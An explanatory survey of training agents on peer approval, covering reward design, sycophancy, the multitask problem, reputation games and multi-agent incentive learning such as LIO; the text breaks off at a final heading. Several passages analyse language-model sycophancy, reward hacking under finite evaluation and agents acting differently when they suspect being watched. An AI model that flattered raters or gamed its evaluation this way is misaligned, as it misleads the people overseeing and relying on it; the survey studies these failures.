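# Agents trained on peer approval: when it produces cooperation and when it produces approval seeking

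## What it means to be rewarded by approval

An approval reward is a training or incentive signal made up of other agents' praise, blame, ratings, votes or agreement. The approver is the person or agent who gives that feedback. Schoolchildren, employees and politicians learn partly from approval rewards, and so do many artificial systems. AI companies train chat assistants on the preferences of human raters, and some researchers have language models grade one another's answers.

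A group uses approval to encourage honest work, help or correct answers, but an agent that learns to win approval may or may not provide them. Cooperation is behaviour that leaves the group better off on some measure other than approval. Approval seeking is behaviour aimed at getting approval rather than at doing what the approver meant to reward.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic cycle. The agent observes its situation and picks an action using its policy, the rule (today usually a neural network) that turns situations into actions. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new observation and a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high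 reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, R is the reward, and E is an average over random outcomes. R is the only part of this formula that reflects what the designer wants. If R is slightly wrong, the agent learns the wrong thing even though it succeeds at maximizing R.

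*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses chess as an example. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces, it might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Rewarding only wins is easy in chess because the rules determine who has won, and persuasion can't change the result. More generally, the chapter says that the agent must not be able to arbitrarily change how its reward is computed, because that computation defines the task.

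### When the reward is somebody's opinion

Another agent's opinion meets this condition only in a weak sense. The agent being trained cannot set that opinion at will, so formally the approver is still part of the environment and the mathematics still holds. But opinions respond to argument, charm, concealment and returned favours, and training for high reward will strengthen whichever of these wins approval.

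Approvers also see only part of the work. A manager sees the finished report but not the checking behind it. Economists speak of moral hazard when one party's action takes effort and others observe it imperfectly. Approvers have their own interests, too. The manager likes to hear that his plan is good, and a rater with two hundred answers to get through wants to finish. Finally, the approver may be learning as well. Unlike the value of a win at chess, an audience's standards change over time, partly in response to the performances it has seen.

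People also complicate matters by using praise to communicate what they want. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step toward the door. If Fido takes the biscuits as a message that he is going the right way, he ends up indoors. If he simply maximises biscuits, he paces back and forth along the path forever, because each step back lets him earn another biscuit for stepping forward. In three sets of experiments, people training virtual dogs showed a strong bias toward feedback that works as a message, which a reward-maximising learner can exploit in this way.

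The mismatch had already caused problems with machines. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes programs built to maximise the rewards that human trainers gave them. The programs often unlearned their early training or picked up unintended habits that the trainers failed to notice. Blame seems to work on people in the same way as praise. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one. So a sanction, an act of approval or disapproval that rewards or punishes its recipient, can change a person's behaviour a lot even when the reward or punishment is small. A reward-maximising program does not interpret sanctions as messages unless somebody builds it to do so.

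### What approval can produce

Groups have a good reason to use sanctions when they face a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not contributing but all are worse off if nobody contributes than if everyone does. Suppose four people share a flat. An hour of cleaning takes 1 unit of comfort from the cleaner and gives the household 2 units, or half a unit each. Someone who cleans alone ends up half a unit worse off, but if all four clean for an hour, each ends up 1 unit better off.

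*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes the classic analysis, Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of team production. Each member stops working when their share of the extra output is no longer worth the extra effort, which is sooner than is best for the group. If effort is hidden and the members divide exactly what they produce, generally no way of dividing it will fix this, so the team needs something more, such as monitoring or penalties.

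Praise and blame are forms of reward and punishment that take little effort to give. If a thank-you from a flatmate is worth 0.2 units to the cleaner, three thank-yous bring 0.6 units, which is more than the half unit the cleaner loses by cleaning. This produces real cooperation, which a visitor can confirm by looking at the kitchen without counting the thank-yous.

The same thanks can also reward worse behavior, such as flattery, which is winning approval by telling the approver what pleases them. For example, an employee might assure the boss that a failing plan is brilliant. The form of flattery AI researchers study most is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give praise or endorse a stated or implied view against the evidence.

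Agents collude when they approve one another for mutual gain and harm whoever relies on the approval. For example, two colleagues who assess each other's performance can both write glowing reports and get raises at their employer's expense.

Norm capture happens when a group's praise and blame establish and maintain a rule that is useless to its members or unwanted by them. Nobody has to benefit from the rule. For example, everybody in an office might stay until eight because colleagues disapprove of leaving at six, even though the extra hours produce nothing and most of the staff would rather go home.

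### Ten hours of divided effort

A small calculation shows how an agent can slide from useful work into flattery without any change in its character. The agent has ten hours to split between useful work and pleasing the approver. An hour of pleasing earns 0.5 units of approval. An hour of work earns 1 unit, but only if the approver notices it, which happens with probability p. An agent that works for w hours can expect

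p × w + 0.5 × (10 − w) = 5 + (p − 0.5) × w

units of approval. If the approver notices work 40% of the time, each hour of work lowers the total by 0.1. All the effort goes to pleasing, which brings 5 units where ten hours of work would have brought 4. At 60% each hour of work raises the total by 0.1, so all the effort goes to work and earns 6.

Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that incentive pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties, as well as how hard they work. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may drop curiosity and essay writing in favour of whatever the test covers. An agent will divide effort between two tasks only if a little more effort on either brings the same return. If one task always brings a higher return, the agent will put all their effort into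 it.

The switch in the example is sharp only because returns are constant, so the tenth hour of pleasing earns as much approval as the first. In practice, returns usually diminish, as when a boss tires of compliments. If approval from each activity grew with the square root of the hours spent on it, the agent would work 3.9 hours at 40% and 5.9 hours at 60%. Seeing less of the agent's work would still reduce that work by two hours, but not to zero.

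So far the agent cares only about approval. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI and allow for mixed motives. Their agent puts a weight λ on the evaluation and 1 − λ on what the designer wants. They prove that whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation misses some aspect of quality, the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into the missed aspects, generally puts in less, and produces a worse result overall. Sycophancy is one of their worked examples. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward overweights satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the agent puts too much effort into satisfaction.

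The theorem proves there is a loss, but the loss can be small. Suppose the agent in the ten-hour example values work for its own sake, at 1 unit an hour whether or not the work is noticed, but places no such value on pleasing. At 40%, it now works all ten hours as long as λ is below about 0.91, so putting a tenth of its weight on the work itself is enough.

An approver who cannot see any better can still encourage a task by rewarding competing tasks less, as Holmstrom and Milgrom observe. If an hour of pleasing earned 0.3 units instead of 0.5, the agent would go back to ten hours of work even at 40%. They also prove that a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care does best to pay a fixed wage with no incentives, if the job is worthless without care. This assumes the builder will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. People often will, but a program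 that learns only from approval won't, because a constant reward gives it nothing to learn from.

### Wanting praise and deserving it

The weight 1 − λ corresponds to a much older idea. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith separated the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, which is the desire to deserve praise whether or not anybody gives it. He argued that the love of praise alone would only have made man "wish to appear to be fit for society", and would have led him to fake virtue and hide vice. Man needed the second desire to make him "anxious to be really fit".

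Smith believed that the second desire was the stronger of the two in every well-formed mind, but his own account explains why he could not measure it. Somebody who does an admirable thing may also want the praise due for it, and how much each desire contributed "may frequently be unknown even to himself". Other people almost never know, and they tend to guess according to whether they like him. The ten-hour example has the same problem. At 60%, an agent that wants only approval and an agent that cares only about the work both work ten hours, so nobody can tell them apart by their hours. Ho, Cushman and colleagues also encountered this problem. When the task is a single choice, such as pressing the right lever, a learner who wants the reward and a learner who reads it as a message behave identically.

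Behaviour becomes more informative when approval stops. In *Social is special*, a writer called Allen starts writing short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, and continues after the mentor stops reading his work. A pure reward maximiser would eventually give them up. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ in a similar way, by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This is a good test but an imperfect one, because habits outlast rewards for a while, and an agent that suspects it is still being watched may keep behaving as if it were.

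It also helps to see what an agent does when it could corrupt the signal. Smith describes a man who bribes all the judges in his lawsuit. He wins the case but can't learn from the verdict whether he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed the judges.

### Four questions about any approval reward

The incentive to approve accurately depends on who is approving. The flatmates who say thank you have to use the kitchen themselves, so they have a reason to thank the right person, whereas the colleagues who assess each other don't suffer the consequences of a false report.

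The result in the example depended entirely on p, which represents what the approver can see. Smith observed that mathematicians, whose results can be proved, rarely formed cliques to promote their friends and disparage their rivals. Poets did this all the time because their merit is a matter of taste, and even the amiable Joseph Addison led a small cabal against Alexander Pope. Smith's evidence is anecdotal, based on two mathematicians he knew and what he had read or heard about the others, but it is plausible that managing people's opinions helps most when nobody can check the work.

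By approving, an approver may gain pleasure, a favour in return, safety from other people's disapproval, or nothing. This largely determines how much approval an agent earns by pleasing them, which is the 0.5 in the example. An approver who enjoys compliments gives more approval for them.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes behaviour toward high reward. The economic models assume that the agent finds the best available policy, but real learners fall short of it by widely varying amounts. At 40%, full-time pleasing earns 5 units and full-time work earns 4. An employee who pays only loose attention to what earns praise could go a whole career without noticing the difference, but a program that runs through millions of trials will find it.

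## Reputation and helping: people and learning agents

Reputation works as an approval reward when people prefer to help those with a record of helping. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. For example, A helps B, and later C, who knows A's record, helps A. B need not return the favour, and A and C may be strangers. Anyone who hears about A's conduct is an approver, and their approval is valuable to A because it brings help later.

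### What a good name is worth

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, turned this idea into a game. Players meet in random pairs, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can help, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or refuse, which changes neither payoff. The same two players almost never meet again, so a selfish donor has no direct reason to help.

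Suppose everyone else helps unless they know that the recipient refused to help last time. A donor knows a recipient's last act with probability q. A player who refuses saves c but has a bad name until their next turn as donor. Whenever they are the recipient in the meantime, there is a probability q that the donor knows about the refusal and withholds b, so each such turn costs them q × b on average. Each round is as likely to make a player donor as recipient, so in a long game a player receives once, on average, between two turns as donor. Helping therefore pays if q × b is greater than c, or

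q > c/b

If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, selfish players keep helping only if donors know more than a third of the reputations they encounter. If donors know half of them (q = 0.5), a player who refuses to help saves 1 point but loses an expected 1.5 points of future help. At q = 0.2 the expected loss is only 0.6 points, so selfish players stop helping.

Short games need better information, because a player may never benefit from a good reputation. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same cost and benefit, the threshold is 2 rounds if everybody's record is public, 5 if q is 0.5, and 11 if q is 0.4. The share of players who check reputations must also be above a certain level, or players who never help will earn more and take over.

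In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, each player had a reputation score that rose by one for helping and fell by one for refusing, and strategies spread in proportion to the points they earned. In a run with 100 players, public scores and help that gave the recipient ten times the points the helper lost, after 166 generations every player was helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. Cooperation was harder to sustain when only about ten onlookers saw each act, especially in larger groups, where they were a smaller share of the players. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

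### Punishing the people who refuse cheats

This way of keeping score, called image scoring, penalizes refusals equally whether or not the other player deserved help. Suppose Ann, who has always helped, meets Bob, who never does. If she refuses him, her score falls, and other players may then refuse her. At q = 0.5, she saves 1 and loses 1.5. A player who cares only about reputation should therefore help Bob.

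This is approval seeking, although it looks like generosity. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, observe that someone who helps everyone to protect their score and someone who helps everyone out of kindness have very different intentions, but both help Bob. In the 1998 simulations, indiscriminate helping led to endless cycles when strategies could mutate. Players who checked reputations drove out those who never helped, indiscriminate helpers then spread by chance, and their generosity let the players who never helped return. When players considered only their own score and ignored the recipient's, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative, because a good score did not make a player more likely to receive help.

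One solution is to let donors choose whom to help. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models donors who can give to anyone in their group, so they can pass over a cheat and help someone else. Cooperation was almost maximal in this model, whereas random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection.

Another approach is to judge a refusal by who was refused. The table shows four simple rules, as defined by Smit and Santos (2024) in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*. Each entry is the donor's reputation after the act.

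| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing, Ann can refuse to help Bob and keep her good reputation. Under stern judging, she keeps it only if she refuses, so a player who wants only approval has a reason to withhold help from cheats. Under shunning, she gets a bad reputation whatever she does.

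A more elaborate rule can also consider the donor's own reputation. This gives eight situations, each of which can be judged good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 judging rules. Combining them with the 16 possible rules about when to help gives 4,096 strategies. As Nowak and Sigmund recount, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa analysed all of them and proved that, under certain conditions, only eight, known as the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and resist invasion by every other strategy. These eight agree on five verdicts. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's reputation was before, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The other three verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Simple standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring and shunning are not.

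It is less clear that people judge this way. Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review covers experiments in which players can give money to others who will never be able to repay them. People cooperated more when they also knew whom their partner had faced before, as the theory predicts. But players who had justifiably refused a cheat tended to give more in the next round, as if they expected the refusal to count against them. Many players were more than twice as likely to give if others would hear about it. Some gave even when they knew nobody would, which a desire for reputation can't explain.

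### When observers disagree

The leading eight work if everybody has the same opinion of each player. If observers form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes, the feature that protects Ann becomes a weakness.

Suppose everyone watches every act and uses stern judging, but each observer misreads one act in a hundred. If two observers agree about Bob, they will also agree about whoever deals with him next, unless one of them misreads the act, which happens about 2% of the time. If they disagree about Bob, then whatever Ann does to him will seem right to one of them and wrong to the other, so they will usually disagree about Ann too. Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about a typical player. Once everyone has had another turn as donor,

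new d = 0.02 × (1 − d) + 0.98 × d

If observers start in full agreement, their disagreement d rises to about 17% after ten turns and 40% after forty. It eventually approaches 50%, where knowing one observer's opinion doesn't help predict another's. More careful observers take longer to reach this point, but they still reach it. Under image scoring, disagreement stays at 2%, because nobody's opinion of Bob affects their opinion of Ann.

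Stern judging is the worst case, but other norms have the same problem. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when observers make perception errors. Even when one of the eight evolves, cooperation can fall considerably if errors are common. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (2017), Okada, Sasaki and Nakai simulated individual players and also found that private judgement made cooperation unstable.

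One possible remedy is to let observers communicate with each other. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the work by Hilbe and colleagues, mentions early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. But Nowak and Sigmund point out that gossip can also spread false rumours. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explores another approach, which replaces the verdict of good or bad with a finer score so that a single misreading matters less.

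### Status as payment

A good reputation brings help, but people also value respect for its own sake, and a group can use it to reward members for contributing. The sociologist Robb Willer, in *A Status Theory of Collective Action*, argues that people give status to members who seem to care about the group's interests relative to their own. People infer this from how much a contribution helps the group and how much the giver sacrifices. They judge the sacrifice relative to what the giver has, so $5 from somebody who has $10 is more impressive than $5 from somebody who has $100.

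Willer's theory also explains why people bother to show approval. Rewards usually create a second social dilemma, because each member would like somebody else to provide them. But people form impressions of one another automatically, so giving respect takes little or no effort, and they benefit from the contributions it encourages.

Willer tested the theory in four laboratory experiments, published in 2009. In the first, people who had contributed a lot to a group effort had higher status and more influence over other members than people who had contributed little. Other members also cooperated more with high contributors and gave them more valuable gifts. The second and third experiments replicated these results and ruled out alternative explanations. In all three, contributions earned status because other members took them as a sign that the contributor wanted to help the group.

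In the fourth experiment, contributors learned that other members respected them highly. They went on to contribute more, identified more with the group and saw it as more united. They also reported a stronger wish to help the group, and this statistically accounted for the extra giving. If those reports are accurate, approval increased the weight people put on the group's welfare, which is the 1 − λ of the multitask model. However, people who have just been praised for their generosity may also want to describe themselves as generous.

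Status is relative in Willer's account, so if everyone contributes twice as much, the average member is no more respected than before. Money doesn't have this limit. The effect of status may also wear off. The sociologist Mario Molina studied 130 million contributions and 235 million changes in status among 16 million users of a question-and-answer website. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, he found that high status encouraged the most celebrated users to contribute, but that the effect declined over time.

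People may also pursue status when it does the group no good. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, found that when contributions were public, the most altruistic members gained the highest status and were the most popular partners. Van Vugt and Hardy (2010), in *Cooperation for Reputation*, then ran two experiments in which contributing could not change the outcome, because the group had already secured the shared benefit in one and could not secure it in the other. People still gave more in public than in private, and the audience rewarded their visible sacrifice even when nobody gained from it.

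### A river and an orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people with learning programs in a video game called Clean Up. Five players share a small world with an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they pick. Pollution builds up in the river, and the dirtier it gets, the more slowly apples grow back. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river, while the others can keep picking apples.

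The researchers recruited 120 people and divided them into groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could recognise one another and see who had cleaned the river, and seven in which they were largely indistinguishable. Players earned half a penny per point. When they were identifiable, they cleaned significantly more and the groups earned significantly more points (p < 0.0001 for both). They also took turns cleaning more often, instead of each looking after a territory, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. The extra points show real cooperation because players earned them by collecting apples, not by winning approval.

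Identification made reputations possible, but it may also have made punishment easier. Players could give up 4 points to fine another player 40, and it is easier to fine a shirker you can recognise. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of wanting a good reputation.

For the artificial players, the researchers wrote that desire directly into the reward:

reward = apples − α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it)

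Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. α is between 2.4 and 3.0, and β is between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints, an agent that cleans 4 units less than average loses 10.8 points, and one that cleans 4 units more loses 0.72. The large penalty represents a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the small one a dislike of being exploited.

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition, each for 100 million steps. Like the human participants, the agents cleaned more, got more apples and took turns more when they were identifiable. The turn-taking is notable because the researchers had not told the agents to do it. But the agents don't form opinions of one another, and the program calculates the penalty from the cleaning itself. The result therefore shows how agents behave when their reward depends on an accurate reputation, but not how a group would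 come to judge accurately.

### Learning to judge

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also had agents learn to judge each other, using a method called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). They placed 400 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and its choice applies to all four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. When T is above 1 and S is below 0, this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent always scores higher in a single round by defecting.

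Each agent has two small neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. The other looks at what the neighbours did and gives each of them a rating. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it changes the agent's reward as follows:

reward = payoff × (β + (1 − β) × P)

Here β is the share of the payoff that doesn't depend on reputation. Suppose β = 0.5, T = 1.3 and an agent has four cooperative neighbours. A defector earns 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 from the game and a cooperator earns 4. If their reputations are 0.05 and 0.75, the rewards become 2.73 and 3.5, so cooperating is now the better choice. Oddly, because reputation multiplies losses as well as gains, an agent that cooperates among four defectors loses more the better its reputation is.

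"Good" and "bad" have no meaning when training starts, and agents are not programmed to approve of cooperation. Each agent's judging network learns from that agent's own payoffs, by comparing the payoff each neighbour brings with the average across its neighbours. The agent rates its neighbours, they adjust their behaviour to earn better ratings, and the judging network learns from the payoffs that follow. Neighbours who cooperate bring higher payoffs, so agents gain by rewarding cooperation.

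With LR2, cooperation reached 100% in a mild prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1) and 98% in a harsher one (T = 1.3, S = −0.3). Agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions never cooperated in either game. Ren and colleagues also trained agents that could see reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them. These cooperated 95% of the time in the mild game and not at all in the harsh one. Seeing reputations was enough when the temptation to defect was small, but when it was larger, reputations also had to affect the agents' rewards.

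In every prisoner's dilemma run that the researchers tracked closely, cooperation fell at first because judges had not yet learned to tell cooperators from defectors. Clusters of cooperators survived this period and spread once the ratings improved. At the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even at T = 1.37, where cooperation was hard to sustain.

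The judging network is also penalised for disagreeing with other judges of the same agent. A small penalty weight of 0.2 produced the most cooperation. Without the penalty, judges sent inconsistent signals, a mild version of the problem Hilbe and colleagues studied. When agreement was weighted as heavily as payoffs, cooperation at T = 1.37 was the lowest of all the settings tested. A judge under that much pressure to agree has less reason to look at what its neighbour did.

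### Cooperation that leaves some people out

A group can cooperate a lot and still treat some of its members badly. Smit and Santos simulated a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5 playing the game of donors and recipients, in which helping took 1 point from the donor and gave the recipient 10. The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. The table covered four situations, since the recipient could have a good or bad reputation and could belong to the donor's own group or the other one. Donors subtracted the lost point from the value of helping, and recipients credited any help they received to their own last action in the same kind of situation.

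The researchers chose the judging rule and held it fixed while the agents learned over 250,000 interactions, with 50 repetitions. They could also apply one rule within groups and another between them. They measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group.

Smit and Santos found high levels of both cooperation and fairness when stern judging applied to everybody. When they kept stern judging within groups but used image scoring between them, some populations did equally well, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation, even though neither rule explicitly favours it. Group size probably explains part of the difference. With random pairing, about 92% of a minority agent's partners come from the other group, compared with 10% for a majority agent, so the minority suffers far more when help between groups breaks down.

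The overall rate of cooperation can hide this. If everyone helped majority agents and nobody helped minority agents, 90% of interactions would still be cooperative. Detecting the problem requires comparing how much help each group receives.

### Judges who live with the result

In most of these successes, the approvers could see the conduct they judged and were affected by it. The people in Clean Up wanted apples and could see who was cleaning the river. An LR2 agent lost points when its neighbours defected, so it had a reason to rate them accurately. By contrast, the judging rules in the Q-learning study came from the researchers and could not adapt when the minority lost out.

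The agents also had few ways to win approval except by cooperating. McKee and colleagues' agents had 100 million training steps in which to find a shortcut, but they could not lie about who had cleaned the river. An LR2 agent had to treat its four neighbours alike, so it could not cooperate with one in exchange for a good rating while exploiting the other three. People can win approval in many more ways, such as by enforcing rules that nobody wants or, when buyers and sellers rate each other, by trading favours.

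## Learning agents that influence, pay and fine one another

In McKee and colleagues' version of Clean Up, the program calculated each agent's reputation and built it into the reward. Other researchers let learning agents reward or fine one another directly. This is the simplest form of approval, in which one program sends another a number and the recipient learns from it as it would from any other reward. This section begins with a simpler reward that involves no approval.

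### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for affecting their neighbours' actions:

reward = α × apples + β × influence

The weights α and β are set by hand. To measure influence, the program takes the probabilities of the neighbour's next actions, given what the agent just did. It compares them with the same probabilities averaged over everything the agent might have done instead. The size of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

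influence = Σ p(b | a) × ln[p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here a is the agent's action, the sum runs over the neighbour's possible actions b, p(b | a) is the probability of b after a, and p(b) is that probability averaged over the agent's possible actions. If there are several neighbours, the program adds up the influence on each.

Suppose a purple agent walks toward the orchard half the time and stands still the other half. A yellow agent, busy at the river, leaves for the orchard with probability 0.9 if purple walks and 0.1 if purple stands still. The average is 0.5, so when purple walks, its influence is

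0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

If yellow's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the influence would be only 0.02, and if yellow ignored purple it would be zero.

The formula measures only how much yellow reacts to purple, not whether yellow gains or loses, or whether it approves of purple. Agents in these games can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from anyone it hits. If yellow ran away with probability 0.9 when purple fired and 0.1 when purple didn't, purple's influence would again be 0.37.

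Even so, the influence reward raised the group's score in both games that Jaques and colleagues tested, Clean Up and Harvest. Harvest has no river, but its apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking can destroy the orchard. The table shows the total score of five agents at the end of training.

| What agents learned from | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
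| Apples, with a penalty for unequal scores (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Apples and influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Apples and influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Apples and influence, with each agent predicting the others | 392 | 588 |

Seeing the others' actions explains only part of the gain, because agents that could see them but got no reward for influence scored lower than agents that got the reward.

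Recordings of Clean Up suggest how influence helped. In one successful run, a purple agent moved only when it was going after an apple. A yellow agent that couldn't see that part of the orchard could therefore treat purple's movement as a sign that apples had appeared, and this useful information gave purple influence over yellow.

This worked because yellow was learning too, and its own reward came from apples. If following purple had not helped it get apples, yellow would have learned to ignore purple. In the version with messages, agents learned which messages to send from how much those messages influenced others, but learned how to act only from apples, so a listener had no reason to respond to a useless message. Across 100 training set-ups, agents that were more open to influence also tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and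 colleagues point out that the agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, and that this might not hold if agents met only once.

The choice of settings probably also helped. The researchers tried many settings, including different weights on influence, and reported the ones that performed best. A weight that produced disruptive influence would have lowered the group's score, so it would not have been reported. They acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weights.

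### Giving reward away

Agents can also reward each other for good behaviour. In gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, an agent has an extra action that gives another agent a positive reward. In some versions the giver loses the same amount, and in others the gift comes from a separate budget.

Gifting can help when the main obstacle to cooperation is risk. For example, two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who tries it alone goes hungry, so both may hunt hares instead. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) found that gifting made learners more likely to settle on the better outcome in risky games like this, where nobody gains by letting the other down.

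In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by defecting. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of gifting in this game in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In both, the agents ended up always defecting and scored less than they would have by choosing at random.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why it is hard for agents to learn to give gifts. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to more reward within the same episode (one play of the game). But a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of learning, which usually span many episodes, so the giver's learning algorithm doesn't connect the later increase in reward to the gift.

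### Learning what to pay for

Yang and colleagues' solution is an agent called LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Others. It has a policy for playing the game and a separate neural network, the incentive function, that decides how much to pay each other agent for what it just did. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and the incentive functions hand out rewards.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using everything it received, from the game and from other agents.
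3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function according to how the recipients' changes affected its own score from the game.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus:

effect of a payment on the giver's score = (effect of the payment on the recipient's policy) × (effect of that policy on the giver's score)

The giver knows or estimates how the recipient learns, so it can calculate how its rewards will change the recipient's policy. This calculation is called differentiating through the recipient's learning step. A penalty on the total reward the giver gives out discourages waste.

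One test was a game called the Escape Room, in which one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Suppose the agent at the door raises its payment for pulling the lever by 0.1, and this makes the other agent 2 percentage points more likely to pull it. The agent at the door gets 10 if the lever is pulled and −1 otherwise, a difference of 11, so the higher payment brings it 0.02 × 11 = 0.22 points on average. If the penalty for paying equals the payment, the net gain is 0.12 and the agent should raise the payment.

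Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9 points. Groups of three, which needed two agents at the lever, came close to 8. Ordinary learners finished with negative totals. Learners with a simple "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

In a two-player version of Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they scored nearly as much as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint score. Judged by the total number of apples picked, this is real cooperation, despite the very uneven split.

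The payments also became less accurate over time. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the apple picker with scripted partners, one that cleaned successfully and one that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. For much of training, the picker paid far more for successful cleaning, but after 40,000 episodes it also paid for misses. Its real partner had been cleaning properly for a long time, so the picker probably no longer saw enough misses to keep telling the two apart. An approver in this state would reward a partner that imitated the work without doing it. In the Escape Room, where agents kept trying other actions often enough, the payments remained accurate.

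### Serving others at a loss

LIO agents learn to reward whatever behavior raises their own score, which may not be good for the recipient. Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator scores −3 and the defector scores 0. Defecting is worth 1 point more whatever the other player does, so a reward of more than 1 point for cooperating makes cooperation the better choice. The LIO agent could give up to 3 points.

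The ordinary learner learned to cooperate and LIO learned to defect. Their combined score was close to −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection, but the cooperator bore the whole loss and did worse in game points than if both had defected.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the payments are worth. If they were money, the cooperator might be doing a paid job. But LIO's payments are numbers added to the recipient's training signal, which the recipient can't spend or refuse. They don't reduce the giver's score, and the penalty for issuing them affects only how the incentive function learns. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each gift comes out of the giver's own reward, so the payment is at least a real transfer.

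A similar pattern appeared when Phan and colleagues tested LIO in Coins, a game in which each player has a colour. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another player's colour, that other player loses 2. The results indicated that, with two LIO agents, one usually collected nearly all the coins and rewarded the other for going elsewhere. Yang and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how to stop agents from misusing incentives.

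### Thanks that can be refused

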